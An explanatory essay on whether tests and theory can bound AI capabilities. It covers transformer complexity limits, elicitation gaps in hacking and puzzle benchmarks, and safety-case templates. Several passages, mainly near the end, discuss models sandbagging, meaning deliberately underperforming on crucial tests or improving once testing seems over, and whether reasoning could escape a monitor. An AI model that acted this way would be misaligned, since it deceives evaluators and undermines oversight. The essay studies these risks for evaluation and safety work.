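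Another unconditional theorem, which motivated Kurtulush's study, covers tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. The theorem applies only above a minimum prompt length, which depends on the product of the model's number of attention heads, the size of each head and the bits per number. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that product is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Even if the model had only one layer, the minimum would be 57,344^16 tokens, or about 10^76, and each added layer raises it enormously.

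Unconditional limits are rare because it is extremely hard to prove that no clever circuit can beat them. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the known lower bounds for circuits of unrestricted depth had grown only in proportion to the length of the input, on problems as simple as checking a list for duplicates. In November 2026, an OpenAI paper about multiplying matrices turned out to contain a slightly stronger bound.

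The conjectures behind conditional limits are also less settled than they were a year ago. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed it (GeekWeek, *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*). In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, as most experts expected. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. TC0 and NC1 probably differ, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis also looked safe, so an evaluator who assumes they differ could still be wrong.

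### How written steps raise the limit

A model that can write has an easy way to follow the cups. After each swap it writes down the new order, so the next step needs only the latest line and the next instruction. A list of n swaps takes about n written steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* collects the results for different lengths of chain of thought, where n is the length of the input and precision grows with its logarithm:

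| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every finite-state task, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Nearly all algorithms people use in practice run within such a bound.

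A few written steps add nothing because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain of steps in parallel. If the model writes ten steps and each is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. The circuit finds the one the model would have written and takes the answer from it. This stops working when the number of steps grows in proportion to n, because the number of possible chains then grows exponentially.

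Some newer designs, called looped transformers, get more rounds without writing anything, by feeding their internal values back in as input and running again. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that the number of loops a task needs depends on the depth of its circuit, whereas written steps can simulate the circuit gate by gate, so their number depends on its size. For 1,024 swaps, the pairing method takes 1,023 combinations but only ten rounds, so a looped model could finish in about ten loops if it is wide enough to handle every pair at once. A ceiling that depends on a cap on output tokens therefore doesn't carry over to a looped model.

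### Rounding matters less than it seemed

Most of the proofs behind this table idealise the transformer. They let its numerical precision grow, and many replace softmax, a smooth rule for weighting tokens, with a hard rule that considers only the top-scoring tokens. Deployed models use softmax and round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, so they may be able to compute far less than the table allows.

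Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, showed that such constructions don't need high-precision numbers. Earlier constructions pack information about positions into a single precise number, much as Siegelmann and Sontag packed a whole stack into one neuron. Brösamle and Eckstein spread the binary digits over many neurons, each of which holds only −1, 0 or 1. After every attention step, a small extra network resets any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number, so rounding errors never build up.

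One transformer construction can simulate any Turing machine up to a chosen number of steps. More steps require a larger network, but the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps take roughly twice as many layers as a thousand. A common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

Like Li and Wang's transformer, this one can run long computations with a context window proportional only to the memory in use, provided that it occasionally writes a summary of its progress and continues from the summary alone.

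Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search that fills in a cell, continues, and backtracks when it gets stuck. Six layers were enough when the model summarised its reasoning about every 512 tokens. A six-layer model that kept its whole chain of thought in context did badly on long puzzles, even when its training had included puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem.

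A larger model with 12 layers learned to summarise by training on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. An evaluator who tested it only on short puzzles and assumed it couldn't work much longer than it had in training would have underestimated how long it could work by a factor of hundreds.

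### What an architecture allows and what training finds

Kurtulush's experiment, which earlier supplied the scores for Qwen with and without written steps, also sorted problems by how many steps they take. The GSM8K results for the larger Qwen-2.5-32B were:

| Calculation steps in the problem | Correct, short answer only | Correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
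| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the model showed the same pattern on MATH, a suite of harder mathematics questions. Its short-answer score there fell from 45.5% on the simplest problems to 15.4% on the deepest, while its score with written steps stayed above 82%. On two suites that mostly test factual knowledge, none of the three models gained more than 4.6 points from writing steps.

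Kurtulush also reran the school problems with new names and numbers, in case the models had memorised the originals. The gap between the two conditions stayed about as large. The experiment can't show whether the models needed the written text itself or just the extra computation from producing more tokens, because in a transformer of this kind the two always occur together.

No theorem predicts this result, although it looks like an effect of the serial limit. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, and nothing in the theory prevents 64 layers from doing seven steps of school arithmetic in one run. A TC0 bound doesn't rule out a perfect score on a finite suite, because a very shallow circuit can store the answer key, with one gate to recognise each question. The limits concern tasks whose inputs can be any length. The falling scores Kurtulush reports are evidence about what training put into these weights,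 which may be much less than the architecture allows.

Theorists distinguish expressivity from learnability. An architecture can express a task if some setting of its weights gives the right answer to every input. The task is learnable if a training procedure can find such a setting from a realistic amount of data. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives cryptographic functions as an example of tasks that are expressible but not learnable. A short program can encrypt a message with a secret key, so the function is easy to compute. But if the cipher is secure, a learner without the key can't work out how to reproduce the function from examples of its output.

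A proof that an architecture can't express a task covers all weights, so it applies to every training method. Proving that the architecture can express the task only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that transformers are hard to train on finite-state tasks that they prove a large enough transformer can do.

A limit on what a model can learn through training would be lower than a limit on what its architecture can express, and therefore more useful to an evaluator. It would also be much less reliable, because a limit derived from one training method may no longer hold once someone invents a better method, as happened with Bai and colleagues' multiplication network.

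### Counting operations

Some limits can be proved without complexity theory, because every system can do only a limited amount of arithmetic. Suppose a large model uses a trillion weights for each token. Each weight takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the weights require about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Attention takes more operations as the text gets longer. For 100 layers, vectors of 10,000 numbers and a million tokens of text, it adds about 4 × 100 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 4 × 10^12 operations per token. Rounding the total up gives 10^13 operations per token.

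If the system performs at most 10^13 operations per token and may write at most a million tokens, it can perform at most 10^13 × 10^6 = 10^19 operations. Suppose the task is to find a random 80-bit key by trying every possibility. There are 2^80 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Testing a key takes many operations, but even if it took only one, the system could test only about one key in 120,000. No wording of the prompt can therefore make it search all the keys.

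That calculation rules out an exhaustive search, but not a faster method. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the aim is to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three variables. With 80 variables there are again 2^80 possible settings, but methods known for more than a decade take roughly 1.31^80 steps, or about two billion, which is well within the same budget of 10^19 operations.

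The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a guess about the limit of such improvements, namely that the work for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even with the best possible method. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the algorithm that refuted it, which counts all the solutions to a puzzle in less than exponential time. Nobody will use the algorithm soon, and Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* notes that, according to Anthropic's paper on the result, it implies nothing about solving such puzzles in practice. Still, anyone who had claimed that no system could ever beat exponential growth on 3-SAT would have been wrong.

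To rule out every method, an evaluator needs a proof about the problem itself, and existing proofs tend not to help. OpenAI's matrix paper established that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, whatever the method. But a matrix that fits into a million tokens has at most about 1,000 rows and columns, and 1,000^2.25 is under six million, far fewer operations than a model performs to produce a single token. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP describe how the work grows as a matrix gets larger, which doesn't give a usable figure for any particular matrix. They also don't settle whether P equals NP, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

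### Whether these limits help an evaluator

Yuan and colleagues observe that longer outputs, more layers or outside programs lift many of these limits. A model that can run Python doesn't need to track cups itself, because a few lines of code will do it. Tools also change how long the key search would take. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need 14 days for 2^80 operations, or about 38 years to test 2^80 keys at a thousand operations each. An evaluator can set the token limit and remove the tools in a company's own product, but not in a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded.

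The limits that remain are mostly too high to matter. A model that may write polynomially many steps can solve everything in P, and it is hard to think of a dangerous task that humans can do but that lies outside P. Complexity classes don't apply to many dangers, because they describe how work grows as the input gets longer. A recipe for a nerve agent, for example, is one fixed text of perhaps a few thousand words, and any architecture with a large enough output limit can express it. An evaluator wants to know whether training put the necessary knowledge into the weights, which circuit theory does not address.

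Researchers can also read too much into the theory. Yuan and colleagues illustrated their barriers with low scores on difficult mathematics, including 23% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a set of competition problems, and took these to reflect the intrinsic difficulty of such reasoning. Before the end of that year, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP. The theorems about fixed-depth transformers were still correct, but they didn't apply to systems that could generate as much text as they needed.

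Resource limits are most useful where the defender chooses the problem. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possibilities, and the same supercomputer would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A developer can therefore be confident that no model will break into a system by guessing such a key, although a model might find a flaw in the cipher or persuade an employee to hand over the key.

The one-run limits may be useful for monitoring. If a harmful plan needs more consecutive steps of reasoning than a model can manage internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. But the proved thresholds are far too high to establish that any real plan would require this. Evaluators would have to rely on measurements like Kurtulush's, which only describe what particular models did on particular problems.

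## The argument that tests show only a lower bound

If the provable limits are mostly too high to matter, an evaluator who wants an upper bound has to get it from tests. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, think tests can't provide one. They argue that more testing won't help as long as evaluators judge a model's abilities only by its behaviour.

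### Why an evaluator can't tell when to stop

When a model scores 5% on a benchmark, an evaluator can try a better prompt, then add tools, allow more attempts, and train the model on similar problems. Suppose the score rises to 40% and the next ten ideas don't raise it further. The model may have reached its limit, or the evaluator may have run out of good ideas. Barnett and Thiergart's central point is that there is no principled way to tell which.

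An upper bound can also become outdated, because developers keep training a model after its first tests and outsiders keep inventing ways to use it. A bound based on the methods available in March doesn't cover a method invented in June.

Models can also learn a skill from their context, such as a manual or a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Suppose a dangerous task needs four skills, and a model has three but fails every test of the fourth. To call the model safe, an evaluator would have to know that no document could teach it the fourth. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails all four tests might look safe but still reach the required level on each skill when given the right material. This is a problem when the whole task is too dangerous to run and evaluators test its component skills instead.

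Some people have proposed fine-tuning a model to bring out whatever ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where humans can provide the training examples, as they can for known types of security flaw. But humans can't provide examples of an attack that no one has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the danger is misuse by people, evaluators only have to outdo the attackers, and they can have real advantages. A developer can give evaluators a version of the model without safety training and let them fine-tune it for the dangerous task, neither of which ordinary customers can do. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought the leading companies were far from able to stop a determined state from doing so. Still, many of the upper bounds that developers claim are about misuse, so the claim that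 "evaluations cannot establish upper bounds" is stronger than the argument supports.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows

The main example for this argument is GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% and then 100% on the buffer-overflow tests in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, which Meta released in April 2024. In these tests, the model received the source code of a small program and had to produce an input that exploited a flaw in it. In Meta's original setup, the reply could contain only the answer, with no reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, where 1.0 is a full pass and lower scores give partial credit, so the percentages are average scores rather than shares of flaws exploited. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking.

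Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the format was unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by guessing, testing the guess and revising it. Their system, Project Naptime, let models reason at length and gave them a code browser, a debugger, the ability to run Python, and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's original prompt for comparison:

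| Model | Original prompt, one try | Original prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one try | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Every success with the original prompt was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. An evaluator who kept resampling with that prompt might have mistaken the plateau for the model's limit.

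Even with Naptime, the two weaker models scored far behind the others, but those scores may not have been their ceilings. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The gap was smaller on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. After the researchers removed an unintended easy solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with either ten or twenty plain tries, and 0.55 with twenty Naptime tries.

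Although the score of 0.05 was a very poor estimate of what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the suite, the practical conclusion Meta drew from it was about right, at least for the models of the time. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, because a researcher has to find out where to look, while every test program contained a flaw that was easy to locate.

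### What a larger budget buys

Naptime changed the prompt, the tools and the number of steps at once. More recent studies hold the model fixed and vary one thing at a time, most often the token limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its hacking tasks with limits of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the top limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford. The performance of many older models had levelled off at low token counts, and until about November 2025 a low limit had little effect on the results.

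A low token limit also produces scores that look just like those of a model that can't handle long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that models needed with the time that skilled people would take, using AISI's own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions, though individual tasks vary widely. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person four hours.

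In MirrorCode, a benchmark suite from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on the suite and made progress on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond hacking. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, well past the limits that published results normally use:

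| Suite | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
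| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains in the top two rows varied a lot between models. The software suites gained little partly because their usual limits are already high. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two suites when it starts from one million tokens. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on how tight the limits were in the first test.

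Letting models submit further answers raised their results by 14.2 points even on HealthBench, which looks like the best candidate for a ceiling because every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget between ten short runs instead of one long one, the share of tasks with at least one decent answer rose from 50% to 78%. More runs still improved the score after longer runs had stopped helping. They therefore attribute weak gains to their test procedure and call their results a conservative lower bound.

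Sometimes extra tokens don't help. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely changed one model's success rate on Cybench, a suite of hacking challenges, even though the model had reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to calculate how each would have scored with less money. Higher spending produced more successes on Cybench, although unevenly, but no meaningful improvement on a suite of defensive security work.

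Plateaus can also appear later than expected. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated computer networks and found that performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues examined runs of up to 100 million tokens on one of these networks and found that two of five models leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to be stuck, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack.

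These flat results are the best evidence against a sweeping version of Barnett and Thiergart's argument. An evaluator who gives a model twenty times the budget and sees no change has learned that a shortage of tokens wasn't the problem. The model may still have lacked a tool, a hint or some training.

### More attempts and more training

Whether repeated attempts help depends on why the model fails. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three cases mathematically. The model may have some chance of producing the right answer but not produce it in the samples drawn, which more samples will fix. The samples may include the right answer but the judge may pick a different one, which takes a better judge to fix. Or the model may have no chance of producing the right answer, in which case neither more samples nor a better judge will help. If q is the model's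 chance of success on a task, the share of tasks solved approaches 1 − P(q = 0) as the number of samples grows, even with a perfect judge.

That is, in a sense, a ceiling for a given model with a given prompt, but samples alone can't distinguish a q of zero from a q of one in a billion. Under ordinary sampling every token has some chance of appearing, so q is rarely exactly zero.

Being able to recognise a correct answer matters as much as generating many answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure counts a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. A hacker with a test copy of the target can recognise the answer that works, but someone asking an obscure question about ancient languages probably can't, and may get little benefit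 from one correct answer among eleven wrong ones.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 suites. Their calculation also assumes a perfect judge, who picks a correct answer whenever any of the 210 is correct. With this judge, average accuracy is 95.2%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each suite, at about 55 times the cost. The 82% is the reduction in the error rate, averaged over the suites.

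The gap between the pooled score and the best single score doesn't measure any one model's elicitation gap. If two models each answer a different half of the questions in a suite, the best single score is 50% and the pooled score is 100%, even if neither model could ever exceed 50%. Fowler and colleagues reduce errors by 54% just by choosing the best model for each question. Neither figure isolates what one model gains from its own ten tries.

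This calculation also ignores the resources the perfect judge would need, and on multiple-choice suites the judge accounts for nearly all of the pooled score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of the harder GPQA questions, one answer from each of the 21 models gives a pooled score of 100%. With four options per question, 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time.

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison, though it changes the weights. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on synthetic examples of hacking work. On one suite of hacking challenges, the training raised the model's single-attempt score from 2.0% to 7.7%. Giving the untrained model a second attempt raised its score only to 3.0%.

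### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent claim to have found a ceiling by testing came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

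Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks. On River Crossing, it mostly happened at three pairs, a puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

Two further results made this look like more than ordinary difficulty. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the collapse came at roughly the same problem size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

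Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and that the study had marked models as failing these puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to list, so 64,000 tokens run out at 12 or 13 disks. Some models had also stopped partway through a long list and noted that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models nearly always solved the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

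In the first version of the reply, Lawsen overestimated how many tokens the models were using, and in the corrected version he conceded that the collapse came well before the output limit. He also ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main answer to Lawsen was that the errors came early. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of space. They also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, to test whether random sampling was causing the mistakes. It did worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% before.

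In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for both sides. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also easily solved puzzles with three pairs, the size at which Apple's models had mostly failed. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed from about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

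Small random errors that accumulate over many moves could also explain the Tower of Hanoi result. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks (0.99^31), 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten, although it is no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with shuffled labels on the disks so that they couldn't recite a memorised answer. Accuracy fell with length as the explanation predicts. Accumulated errors can't explain every failure, since the models Apple tested failed at River Crossing within 11 moves, but they fit the Tower of Hanoi, which got the most attention.

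If small errors are the cause, a system that catches them should go much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built one that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It calls a small model separately for each move, with only the information that the move requires. It throws away replies that show warning signs, such as a broken format, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

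p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of completing all 20 disks is about 99%, compared with effectively zero without voting. Meyerson and colleagues did not need a reasoning model.

Shojaee and colleagues could fairly object that this misses their point. They banned tools because they wanted to know how well the models reason unaided, and they compared tool use to a student asking for software in an exam on integration by hand. In the 20-disk system, people decided how to break the puzzle into steps. But then the ceiling applies only when a model writes out every move in a single reply, with no tools and no checking. That narrower claim has held up quite well for the models Apple tested, at least on the Tower of Hanoi. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) even describes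 a similar sharp collapse across nine families of puzzles, in a study that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The narrower claim does not establish a barrier in reasoning itself, although newspapers had repeated that conclusion within days.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Some AI safety researchers think that the argument from GPT-4 Turbo is out of date. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This training teaches much of what an evaluator would otherwise have to elicit. A model that has learned through millions of attempts to reason at length, use a debugger and check its own results doesn't need Project Naptime to elicit those skills. On this view, the elicitation gap has stayed about the same or shrunk since GPT-4.

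If that's right, evaluators can put a rough bound on the gap. They assume that training has brought out most of what the model can do at that budget on the types of task developers train on. To be cautious, they also assume that better elicitation could make the model equally good at messier tasks. If a model can complete well-specified programming jobs lasting four hours but runs a small shop badly, the evaluator would assume that somebody could get it to run the shop competently for four hours. If the model would still fall short of a dangerous ability under that generous assumption, the developer has a rough upper bound on what it can do.

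Some of the measurements support this. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles the programming work that developers train models for, rose almost not at all with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less than older ones on all five suites when a budget was split between separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with separate attempts than in one long run.

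The hacking results suggest otherwise. A program can check those answers too, yet newer models gain more than older ones from a long run, so a test with a low limit now misses more than it used to. People who think the gap is stable can reply that they only meant the budgets used in training. They expect that spending far more would only match the results of a model released six months to a year later, and at an impractical price. AISI's $10 runs suggest that the price isn't always impractical.

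The inference from trained tasks to messy ones is harder to defend. It assumes that a model's hidden abilities in areas without automatic grading are no greater than the abilities it shows in areas with automatic grading. That may usually be true, but a model learns from far more than its graded exercises. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss. Its score on programming tasks would not put an upper bound on its ability to notice those threats.

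The other difficulty is new methods, such as the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. It got much more out of the same kind of network. Before reasoning models became public in late 2024, an evaluator could have tried every familiar prompt and tool on the existing models and concluded that little was left to find. Developers now replace their best models within months, so nobody works on one long enough to rule out another such surprise. By contrast, thousands of researchers spent years finding uses for BERT, a language model from 2018.

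Suppose someone claims that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the original training compute, could get one of today's models to do almost all AI research. Most people in the field would probably doubt it, but no one has run an experiment that could refute it. Those who think there is a limit to how far a model's abilities can exceed its test results would extrapolate from what past elicitation efforts have achieved, which seems sensible. Their upper bound would then be based on that extrapolation, with the model's failed tests as only one input.

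The limits of testing matter most for dangerous biology. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with it, the results are hard to check automatically, and few people can openly try to elicit the ability. An evaluator therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning has already elicited it, and has to infer a bound on the ability from how well the model does on other tasks.

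## The argument that absence can be shown under stated assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's argument concerns everything a model could ever do, for anyone, with any method. People who write safety cases think a safety claim doesn't need to cover that much. An engineer's weight limit for a bridge applies to ordinary traffic between inspections, and it isn't wrong just because an earthquake could bring the bridge down. A developer could set a similarly narrow ceiling on an AI model by claiming only that a certain kind of person, with a certain kind of access and for a limited time, could not use the model to cause a certain kind of harm.

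Developers would set out this claim, and the evidence for it, in a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case must state its scope (which system, in which setting) and its objectives (how safe is safe enough). The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Critics say they can create a false sense of security, and there is little hard evidence about how well they work.

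In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for an AI's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Only an inability argument depends on a limit on what the model itself can do, and it has to hold even if someone removes every safeguard.

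### The cyber inability template

The most detailed published pattern for such an argument comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AISI. They start with a broad claim and replace it, step by step, with narrower ones that evidence can support directly:

1. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
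2. That claim splits in two, one part covering conventional attacks and the other covering novel attacks that don't resemble anything hackers do now.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.
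4. Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so each risk model gets proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict success at the real thing. Here they are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a hidden string in a practice system. One suite tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them.
5. The evaluators then report that the system did not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on either suite.

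The apprentice's score matters because a percentage on a hacking suite means little by itself. If non-experts with only internet search solve 20% of the challenges and apprentices solve 45%, a system that scores 30% is still below the level at which it would turn a non-expert into an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to get these baselines from experiments with real people, though they point out that study volunteers may be less motivated than criminals.

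Developers test the easiest risk models rather than all of them, reasoning that a system that can't help with the simplest serious attack is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible if models and people find the same things difficult, which isn't always the case.

How much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker. If the risk model concerns amateurs, limited elicitation may be enough. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains shrink and no known method would predictably add much. Barnett and Thiergart could still object that there is no principled point at which to stop. But under the template, evaluators only have to establish whether they have tried everything this particular attacker could try, which is an easier question.

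The branch about novel attacks can't rely on tests, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. Instead, the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. That may be a good policy, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what the model can do, and it depends on the developer keeping control of the weights.

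### What elicitation has to assume

The Redwood Research analysis *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the reasoning behind such tests in four steps. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, such as the number of water companies that amateurs will break into with the model's help in a year. They then build a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from it to an upper bound on the risk measure.

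Evaluators may use elicitation to bound what a human user could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They can support this bound by comparing their own labour and skill with the attackers'. They may also want to bound what the model would do by itself on inputs they never tried, and for that they have to explain why it did badly in the test. For example, a customer's files might contain a hint that the model lacked in the test, or signs that testing is over, which could lead a model that had been deliberately underperforming to perform better.

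One way to show that a model lacks a capability is to prompt a helpful-only version, which developers have trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones. A low score is evidence of a limit on what the model can do only if evaluators have listed the reasons it might underperform, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. One possible reason is a leftover reluctance to do harm, but this would also show up during helpful-only training, where developers could correct it. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most.

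Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, using some problems for training and others for testing. They then have to show that whatever factor holds the model back on the test problems also holds it back in training, that training penalises this factor, and that the penalty removes it.

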